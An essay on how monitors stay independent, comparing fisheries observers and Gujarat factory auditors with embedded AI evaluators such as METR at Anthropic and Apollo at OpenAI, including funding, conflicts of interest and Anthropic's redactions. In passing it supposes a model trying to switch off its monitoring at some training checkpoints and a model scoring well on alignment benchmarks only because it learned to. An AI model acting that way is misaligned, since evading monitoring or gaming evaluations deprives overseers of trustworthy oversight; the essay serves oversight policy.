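Monitors can lose their independence even when the industry they oversee doesn't pay them. Taxpayers fund the US officials who collect royalties from oil companies, but in 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that nearly a third of the staff in one royalty office had socialized with oil and gas companies and accepted gifts from them.

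### How fisheries pay for observers

A government can pay for observers out of taxes, charge the fleet a fee, or make each vessel hire its own. If taxes fund the observers, vessel owners can't control the observers' pay, but the amount of monitoring depends on the budget, as it does in New England.

In Alaska, NMFS charges a fee to vessels with partial observer coverage. Federal law allows a fee of up to 2 percent of the value of the fish, and the rate has been 1.65 percent since 2021. A vessel that lands $500,000 of fish in a year owes $8,250 whether observers join all of its trips or none. The money goes into a common fund, from which NMFS pays its contractor, and since 2013 the agency has chosen which trips observers join. An owner can't save money by avoiding observers, or punish a strict observer by hiring a different company. However, the fund shrinks when fish prices fall, which can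 reduce monitoring.

Owners of Alaskan vessels with full coverage mostly hire observers directly. They can choose any observer company with a federal permit and switch if dissatisfied. NMFS limits the harm by training the observers, debriefing them and deciding who stays certified, so owners don't set the standards. A company still has a commercial reason to stop assigning an observer whom several skippers dislike, and the data would not show that decision.

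Conflict-of-interest rules address some of the problems that the funding arrangement doesn't solve. In Alaska, observers and the companies that employ them may not have any other financial interest in the fishery or accept gifts from the businesses they monitor. Observers may not work on a vessel whose owner used to employ them, or seek a job with a vessel while they work for an observer company. They also normally can't spend more than 90 days in a year on the same vessel, which limits friendships as well as financial ties. But an observer can resign and join a crew, so observers can still hope for future work on a vessel.

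### The herring monitors

The best-known dispute over who pays for monitors reached the US Supreme Court. In 2020, NMFS issued a rule that aimed to put monitors on half the trips by certain vessels fishing for Atlantic herring. If a selected trip didn't already have a publicly funded observer, the owner had to hire a monitor from an approved company. The agency estimated a monitor would cost the owner up to $710 a day and could reduce the owner's yearly returns by up to 20 percent.

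Fishing companies challenged the rule in two cases, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and *Relentless v. Department of Commerce*. They accepted that the agency could make them carry monitors but denied that it could make them pay for them. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries law, expressly requires industry to pay for observers in three situations: on foreign vessels, in certain quota programs and in the North Pacific. The companies argued that Congress would have mentioned herring vessels if it had wanted them to pay too. The government replied that businesses normally pay the cost of following a rule, and that the act also allows other measures "necessary and appropriate" for managing a fishery.

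Two appeals courts sided with the agency. The court in *Loper Bright* relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In June 2024, six of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to overrule *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they can still consider an agency's view.

The justices had agreed to consider only the question about *Chevron*. They did not decide whether herring vessels had to pay for monitors or rule against observers or industry fees in general. They sent both cases back to the lower courts. In July 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island reconsidered *Relentless* without *Chevron* and upheld the rule again. NMFS had already suspended the program in April 2023 because it lacked the money for its own share of the costs.

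Alaska's fee is more legally secure because Congress wrote it into the law. A US agency that wanted AI developers to pay for monitors would be safest with an equally explicit law, since judges would no longer defer to its reading of a vague one. The herring cases are much less informative about capture, because the owners objected to the cost and neither side's argument depended on whether a monitor chosen and paid by the owner would be independent.

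### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Much better evidence on that question comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator, which could close the plant or cut off its electricity. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so a strict auditor risked losing the client.

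The researchers worked with the regulator to change this for two years. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants into a new system and left the rest in the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

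The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent, to roughly 6 percent of readings.

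Some auditors worked in both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the researchers' choice of auditors doesn't fully explain the difference.

Plants in the new system also emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than those in the old one, a modest reduction relative to how much plants differ from each other. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

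The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A simple calculation suggests why they might work best together. Suppose an honest report of a violation gives an auditor a 30 percent chance of losing a client worth $10,000 in future profit. Honesty then costs the auditor $3,000 on average. If engineers re-check 20 percent of readings, the penalty for a false one has to exceed $15,000 to outweigh that, because

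0.20 × $15,000 = $3,000.

If someone else assigns the auditors, they no longer lose clients by being honest, so a much smaller penalty is enough. But assigned auditors can still skip the work. An auditor who saves $100 by staying home and inventing a reading will do so unless the expected penalty is above $100. At the same rate of re-checking, that requires a penalty of more than $500.

In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits. The results probably apply well to fisheries, where two people can weigh the same basket. At an AI developer, they apply best to measurements that someone else can repeat, such as benchmark scores. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a training run was likely to have rewarded deception, so it would be unfair to cut one evaluator's pay because the other disagreed.

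### Evaluators that decline payment

Several of the nonprofits now working inside AI companies, including Transluce, avoid the auditors' conflict by not charging. METR is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo also has a conflict-of-interest policy and wants evaluation to model itself on larger, established industries.

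METR does accept free tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR mostly used the tokens it received for its autumn assessment at Anthropic to analyze data. METR's staff spent roughly 140 working days on the assessment over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

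An evaluator needs tokens to test a model, much as an observer needs a bunk to stay on a vessel. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which is a benefit beyond what it needs to assess the company's models. METR could reduce the conflict by accepting free tokens only for assessing the company that supplies them and buying the rest. Buying them might be expensive, which is why getting them free creates a conflict.

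### "Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?"

The harshest critic of this arrangement is SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded that METR is not, four days after Dario Amodei named it as an example of the evaluators he wanted. Gyges considers Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks so misleading that it could undermine real oversight.

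Gyges objects mainly to friendships between METR and lab staff. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would have a conflict, as would one whose managers had lived with or dated the company's managers.

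Besides the tokens, Gyges points to METR's links to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the organization that METR split off from. Gyges says that METR has mostly cut that tie but recently received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

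Gyges also says METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to keep track of a company with thousands. Finally, Anthropic can remove METR if it becomes inconvenient, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision.

METR itself disclosed the social ties, though Gyges gives no example of one changing a finding. The money from RAND would matter if METR thought it might lose its next grant over a critical report, but a grant that passes through another institution is a weak way to exert that pressure. METR could help readers judge by publishing what share of its budget each large donor provides. Gyges is right that METR can't watch all of Anthropic, but METR's assessment covered a few specific questions, for which a small team may be enough. The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement is the hardest to answer, because neither better disclosure nor more staff would change that.

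Nine days later, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views, and she wasn't replying to Gyges. She thinks that outside groups can play a valuable role, but that companies don't yet make standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on it.

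Cotra's argument supports part of Gyges's conclusion, but for a different reason. If she is right, even a government inspector with a thousand staff and no ties to Anthropic would struggle to certify that a model was safe. More independence would make the inspector's judgment more trustworthy, but not much more accurate.

METR's conduct since then is the best evidence against the charge that it is only there for show. In November, it said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A thoroughly captured evaluator would probably have done neither. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR reaches a conclusion that would seriously damage the company.

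Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part, apart from the tokens. It is harder to say that an evaluator is operationally independent when it works in the company's offices, on the company's equipment, and with models that nobody else can provide.

### Accenture

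Accenture could provide far more people. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, Anthropic's share alone would pay for 400 of them, more than ten times METR's staff. Some of the money will go to tools and training instead, but the difference in staffing would still be large.

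Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a bigger conflict than Anthropic's payment for the work. Accenture's yearly revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million from Anthropic would be only about 0.3 percent of it. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a center where both would invest in designing new products. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A report that made customers afraid of Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

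Investors seem to have liked the arrangement. Accenture's shares rose 7 percent in extended trading after the announcement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). That may only be because investors expect other AI companies to buy evaluations too. If those companies do, Accenture would have a reason to protect its reputation for honesty, but also to show future clients that it is easy to work with.

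Financial auditing had a similar problem. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A comparable rule for AI monitors would probably bar Accenture, which began as Andersen's consulting arm, from monitoring Anthropic unless it gave up much of its Claude business.

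In the arrangement's favor, Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also knows how large businesses use AI, which may help it find failures that a small research group would miss. It may be a good choice for testing safeguards, since others can repeat the tests, but it is a worse choice for judging whether Anthropic should delay a profitable model.

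### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on September 29, 2026, doesn't specify which of these arrangements is independent enough. It asks developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee is supposed to oversee the findings and the response. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord leaves out who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

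She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins and to undergo independent quality reviews. She also questions whether a firm can objectively assess controls it helped design. Her company would gain from stricter qualifications because it sells accredited AI assessments, but that doesn't make her wrong about what the accord leaves out.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

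| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

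The commitments are voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly auditor on December 31 and giving it a narrow task. The short deadline also favors auditors that a company already works with, because checking a new one for conflicts of interest takes time.

### Licensed verifiers and government inspectors

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations. These auditors would examine the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. The bill replaced a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act and has not become law.

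Under the bill, the government would set safety outcomes and license private organizations to check for them. Supporters such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball think private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a government agency can. Several states have considered versions of this approach, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has created a pilot that allows up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from liability claims, but it failed in this year's session.

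In most of these plans, the developer would choose and pay its verifier, just as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Licensing verifiers helps because the state can revoke a license. But Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator, and most of their false readings went unpunished. If five verifiers compete for a handful of clients, each loses a large part of its income when one client leaves.

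AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to investigate carefully even though the developer chose it. Insurance should work best for harms that are moderately large and fairly common. An insurer whose policy covers at most $1 billion loses the same amount from a $1 billion accident as from a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Insurers would also have little past data for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

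An AI lab couldn't dismiss a government inspector. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners inside the largest national banks and pays for them with fees on the banks it supervises. A bank can complain about an examiner but can't end the examination. Government inspectors can still be captured, however, as the royalty officials were, and a government that buys a company's models may not want to hear that they are unsafe. The government would also have to compete with AI labs for staff.

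The table compares who holds each power in these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the monitor | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, partial coverage | NMFS and its contractor | The fleet, through a fee | NMFS |
| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | A central pool | The researchers and the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's consent | METR's donors | Either party |
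| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture's consent | Anthropic | Either party, subject to their contract |
| Licensed verifier | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | The developer, by switching, or the licensing authority |
| Bank examiner | The government | The banks, through fees | The government |

### What AI developers could adopt

Pooling fees would be the easiest improvement to start without a new law. Suppose the accord's six signatories each paid $50 million a year into a fund that hired evaluators for all of them. If one company withdrew after a bad report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, whereas an evaluator with a direct contract would lose everything that client paid. The companies could make withdrawal harder by committing the money five years in advance.

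Unlike Alaska's compulsory fee, a voluntary pool could run out of money if all six companies preferred lenient evaluators and stopped contributing. Donors or a government could reduce that risk by providing part of the funding. The companies should also not control the fund's board, or they would be choosing their evaluators together instead of separately.

Central assignment would add more, since Gujarat's auditors had been competing to please the plants that chose them. With so few qualified evaluators, a lottery would often have only two or three candidates after excluding those with conflicts. A company might guess who was coming, but it still couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with more work. The fund would need to match skills to the task before drawing lots, because an expert on biological weapons can't stand in for someone who can search a reinforcement learning run.

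Rotation makes evaluators less likely to befriend the staff they monitor, but it wastes what they have learned. If an evaluator needs two months to learn a company's systems, a four-month stay leaves half the time for useful work, while a two-year stay leaves more than 90 percent. Fisheries can rotate observers every few weeks because trawlers work much the same way in every port. At AI companies, a third of each team could instead rotate out every eight months. Each evaluator would stay for two years, and most of the team would always know the systems. Rotation wouldn't help if the newcomers all belonged to the same social circle, so the fund should recruit some of them from fields such as accident investigation and financial auditing.

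Limits on later employment would address the risk that monitors go easy on a company because they hope to work there. A senior US bank examiner generally has to wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they recently examined. A private evaluation organization in California would have trouble imposing the same rule on its staff, because state law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job. Anthropic or OpenAI could instead announce that it won't hire anyone who has evaluated it within the past year. Some evaluators see the work as a step toward a job at a lab, so they might then be harder to recruit, and the fund might have to pay them more.

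None of these reforms would stop a company from ending an evaluator's access. Without a law, the most a company could do is bind itself in advance, for instance by agreeing to continue access until the current assessment is finished and for 90 days after any notice to leave. The evaluator could then complete its work, so the company would gain little by dismissing it to avoid a bad report.

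## Who controls the report and what follows from it

An evaluator can do honest work and still achieve little if nobody else can check the findings or has to act on them. Fisheries observers hand their findings to a government agency, which keeps most of the details from the public and decides whether to punish anyone. Evaluators embedded in AI labs publish their own reports, but the lab can remove evidence from those reports and no public body has to respond.

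### From the deck to a penalty

Suppose the crew of an Alaskan trawler must notify the observer before bringing each net aboard but fails to do so six times. The observer records each failure in a logbook and normally reports them at the debriefing, which may be weeks later because a cruise can last up to 90 days. Program staff then ask the observer for a formal written statement, according to Faunce and colleagues. One statement can cover all six failures.

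A staff member checks the statement for mistakes and speculation. "The crew emptied the net at 3:40 without calling me" would stay in, but "they were hiding halibut" would probably come out unless the observer had seen the halibut. The observer signs the corrected version. The program then sends it to NOAA's enforcement office in Alaska or, for subjects such as missed emergency drills, to the Coast Guard.

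The enforcement office usually reaches a decision within a year. It may dismiss a statement because it finds no violation, has too little evidence or lacks the staff to investigate. If it finds a violation with mitigating circumstances, it may decline to prosecute. Otherwise it pursues a case, which can combine several statements. NOAA's lawyers can seek a civil penalty, which the vessel's owner can contest before a judge. Federal prosecutors handle crimes. Serious cases can take years. In the *Unimak* case, about five years passed between the observer's report and the guilty pleas.

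### What stays confidential

The Magnuson-Stevens Act makes the information observers collect confidential. Officials can use it to manage fisheries and enforce the rules, and a court can order its release, but the public generally can't look up what an observer recorded on a particular vessel. This protects trade secrets, since rivals could use the position of each haul to find a skipper's best fishing grounds. It probably also makes crews more willing to cooperate with observers.

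The act lets NMFS publish totals as long as they don't reveal any one person's business, even indirectly. In practice, the agency usually combines data from at least three vessels. If it published a total for two, each owner could subtract their own catch and learn the other's. A total for three vessels can still reveal a fourth vessel's catch if the agency also publishes a total for all four.

Outsiders can still see estimates of a fleet's catch and discards, the coverage rate, the methods behind the estimates, and counts of reported violations. A congressional exception for the North Pacific also allows the release of weekly bycatch figures for named vessels. Civil penalties and criminal convictions usually become public with names attached. But someone who suspects that the agency ignored a serious report generally can't read that report. Outsiders also can't recalculate the results in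 Faunce and colleagues' study because its data are confidential.

The agency itself can read everything, since a skipper can't remove the most informative pages before they reach the government. Secrecy therefore stops the public from checking the agency's work, but the agency can still check the skipper's.

### Violations reported in Alaska

Faunce and colleagues examined 20,806 statements that observers in the North Pacific wrote between 1999 and 2020. The yearly number ranged from 166 in 2001 to 2,203 in 2016. To allow for changes in the amount of observation, they calculated a rate for each kind of violation:

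rate = (reported occurrences / observed days) × 1,000.

If observers report 300 occurrences in 30,000 days one year and 400 in 40,000 the next, the rate is 10 per 1,000 days in both years. Before 2019, the public summaries gave only the number of statements, so a year with more observers could look like a year with more crime. The rate can also mislead. In 2005, one safety category had a high rate because a single hose kept tripping an observer on the way to take samples.

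New rules caused the largest changes in reporting, because observers had more rules to check and so reported more violations. When a program for sharing groundfish quotas began in 2008, statements about such programs rose from 23 to 135 in a year. They rose again, from 67 to 212, in 2011, when new limits on salmon bycatch took effect in the Bering Sea. The reporting rate for species that crews weren't allowed to keep also roughly doubled then, even though salmon bycatch was already low.

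Renewed attention to old rules had a similar effect. In 2002, the longliner *Galaxy* caught fire and exploded, killing three crew members. The observer survived. The program then improved its safety training and replaced a vague category of safety statement with four specific ones, and safety reports increased sharply.

Faunce and colleagues also credit a few individuals, whom they call "change agents". The enforcement office hired its first special agent for observers in 1998. The second, who started in 2007, pushed for better training about crews that deliberately biased samples. The third, who arrived in 2015, distinguished between kinds of harassment and separated resolved conflicts from those that needed action. In 2019, 20 years after electronic records began, an analyst who was a former observer began calculating the rates.

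The evidence for these individuals' influence is mostly timing, and new rules often arrived in the same years. All four authors worked for the agencies involved or under contract to one of them. Still, it is plausible that observers report more when someone teaches them what to report and reads what they write. Reports of violations can therefore rise or fall even when crews' behavior doesn't change.

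To see what happened to the cases, Faunce and colleagues compared 2015–2020 with an earlier study of the same program by R. D. Porter.

| Outcome of case | Cases, 2001–2006 | Cases, 2015–2020 | Share, 2001–2006 | Share, 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led to a penalty | 324 | 199 | 36.1% | 7.4% |
| Office declined to prosecute | 381 | 1,592 | 42.5% | 59.4% |
| Office dismissed the case | 119 | 782 | 13.3% | 29.2% |
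| Outcome not known | 73 | 109 | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| All cases | 897 | 2,682 | 100% | 100% |

The paper prints the number of cases in the second period as 2,862, but its own rows add up to 2,682.

The share of cases ending in a penalty fell by almost four fifths, but penalties per observed day fell by about half. The rest of the fall in the share came from an increase in cases. Observers worked an average of 35,397 days a year in the first period and 42,599 in the second. Per 1,000 observed days, penalties fell from about 1.5 to 0.8, while cases rose from about 4.2 to 10.5.

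Faunce and colleagues mainly blame the growing number of rules. They count more than 400 regulations that apply to observers in the program, which trains observers to report when in doubt. This produces many minor or incomplete reports, and the enforcement office doesn't have the staff to pursue them all. But reports of harassment, biased samples and safety problems, which the office calls its priorities, were no more likely than others to lead to penalties. If minor reports were the whole problem, those priority reports should have led to penalties more often.

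A case without a penalty may still have had some effect. Faunce and colleagues report that 59 percent of their cases were declined for prosecution, and they compare this with a national study in which 57 percent of citations ended in warnings and only 4 percent in fines. Many of the declined cases in Alaska may therefore have ended in warnings too. About 19 percent of the Alaska office's incidents came solely from observers, and the office might never have learned of them otherwise.

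### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic is the most extensive published report by an embedded evaluator so far. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR published it on November 5, 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on the computing power used in the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model, as well as interviews and benchmark scores.

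METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The finding covered only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers and are easier to score than most real work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that restriction.

The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks and had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, the company made almost two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. Bot Mutiny gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 figure.

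That interval covers uncertainty within one way of analyzing the data, so it is narrower than the range METR got by varying its assumptions. When METR included models from other developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, wrote that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the team's expectations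 are less likely to have biased it toward finding acceleration.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

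Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is plausible, because a competitor that learned which training methods had worked could copy them without repeating the failed experiments. It would also be odd to warn about the speed of AI progress while publishing information that could increase it.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding about bottlenecks. A reader who doubts that progress can keep accelerating can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or why it dismissed them.

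Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. It may have had one, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

In September, Amodei promised evaluators that they could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) likewise reported that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic kept that promise for METR's conclusions, which were unflattering, but not for the evidence. In October, Anthropic had written that evaluators would share evidence as well as reasoned conclusions, because the company couldn't publish everything itself. Most readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic for the conclusions. This is an improvement because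 METR has less reason to mislead them, but it doesn't help them find honest mistakes.

### The letters to Parliament

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company until December 4 to provide it or explain each redaction.

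Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. On the missing evidence, White conceded, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that Anthropic would continue to assess.

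The letter gave one reason for all the redactions. It explains why Anthropic wouldn't want a competitor to read the redacted material, but not why a committee couldn't read it in private. Byrne (2026) made this point the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material and asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

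Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since members of Parliament and their staff may not have secure systems for storing another company's training data. To reduce that risk, it could let a few people read the report at its London office without making copies. If Anthropic refused that too, commercial secrecy would be a much less convincing explanation for withholding the report. A Commons committee can formally demand documents but has little practical power to force a company in San Francisco to produce them.

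### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

The terms Apollo negotiated for its work at OpenAI give the company a narrower right to redact. Apollo will publish one report on whether training rewards subversion and another on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect it. Each report will describe the methods, conclusions and limits, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable." Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

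The ban on redacting bad news is useful, but bad news can also be confidential. Suppose Apollo finds that a model tried to switch off its monitoring at 12 of 60 checkpoints. OpenAI could say the number of checkpoints would reveal how it trains models, and ask Apollo to write "some checkpoints" instead. The request might be sincere, but readers would no longer know whether the problem was common. Apollo could at least say that it had removed a number readers need.

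Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or it is independently confirmed. This rule is harder to justify. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting. If no log mentions the meeting, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI may then guess who told Apollo, especially if only two people on the list of approved employees were there. Engineers who foresee this may say nothing. A fisheries observer doesn't need the skipper to confirm a deckhand's account before passing it to the agency.

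Apollo's right to disclose a refusal puts some pressure on OpenAI, but readers still won't know what the engineer said. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined, and the subject of each.

The limits on Apollo's access could affect its reports more than any redaction by OpenAI. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

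### An unredacted copy for a government body

Fisheries offer the clearest precedent for this remedy, since NMFS sees data on each vessel that the public doesn't see. A government body that doesn't build AI models could read METR's full report without helping a competitor, if it kept the report secure. It could check whether the redactions were necessary and whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions, then publish a short statement on both.

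The UK's AI Security Institute would be better suited to this than a parliamentary committee. It has technical staff, and White's letter says it already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of the company's models. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A subpoena would be much harder to ignore than Byrne's letter, but members of Congress would need technical help to understand the report. US law already makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization.

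Giving the full findings to an oversight committee inside the company, as Transluce will do at OpenAI, is a weaker substitute. The committee can question OpenAI's managers, but it can't reassure outsiders the way an independent reader could.

Sending the government copies of reports also wouldn't guarantee a response. NOAA's enforcement office can read every statement it receives, yet only 7.4 percent of its recent cases led to a penalty. A government body receiving evaluators' reports would need staff to study them and the power to demand changes, or it might just file them.

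### A public log of redactions

METR's table already resembles a log of redactions, and it has precedents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR had seen the unredacted version and described the redactions in the public one. METR later reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and included a section on redaction decisions, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence. Readers therefore can't assume that an evaluator approved the redactions just because it didn't object to them in its review.

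A fuller log would number each redaction and give its length, the kind of evidence removed, the company's reason, and whether the evidence made the evaluator's conclusion more or less worrying. The last item would help readers most. Suppose a report uses 40 pieces of evidence, of which 24 point to faster progress and 16 to slower, and the company removes 22. If its choices didn't depend on which way the evidence pointed, about 13 of the removed pieces should point to faster progress, and the chance of 17 or more doing so would be about 2 percent.

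Even so, a lopsided log wouldn't prove that the company was hiding bad news. If a company's progress is speeding up, the evidence of that may be what competitors most want. An investigator could use the log to decide where to look, but someone with access to the full report would still have to judge the company's reasons. A log can also leak secrets, because a competitor who reads an entry such as "efficiency gain from a new training method" learns that the method exists. Evaluators would therefore have to keep some descriptions vague.

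### Fixed publication dates

METR published its report a week after the assessment ended, so delay wasn't a problem this time. It could become one if a company spends months arguing over redactions while it releases the model the report covers. A contract signed before the evaluators begin could set a deadline for publication, such as 30 days after the company receives the draft.

It also has to cover passages still in dispute on that date. Leaving them out would let the company suppress them by stalling, but including them would probably lead it to try to redact everything at the start. A compromise would be to publish on time with each disputed passage removed and its place marked, then give a neutral reviewer another month to decide whether to restore it.

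Redactions could expire too. A benchmark score for an unreleased model is valuable to competitors now but probably won't be in a year, after the company has released something better. A training method may stay valuable for longer. The company and the evaluator could set an expiry date for each redaction, and the company would have to justify any extension. Readers would see the redacted evidence too late to influence the original decision, but they could check whether the evaluator had judged it well and whether the redactions had been reasonable.

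None of this should rush the evaluators. If they find something serious in the last week, they should be able to delay the report themselves and say why.

### A duty to answer

Apollo Research warned in its September principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A company can let evaluators publish a damning report and then do nothing. Fisheries observers' statements at least enter a system that is supposed to give each one an outcome, even if that outcome is usually disappointing.

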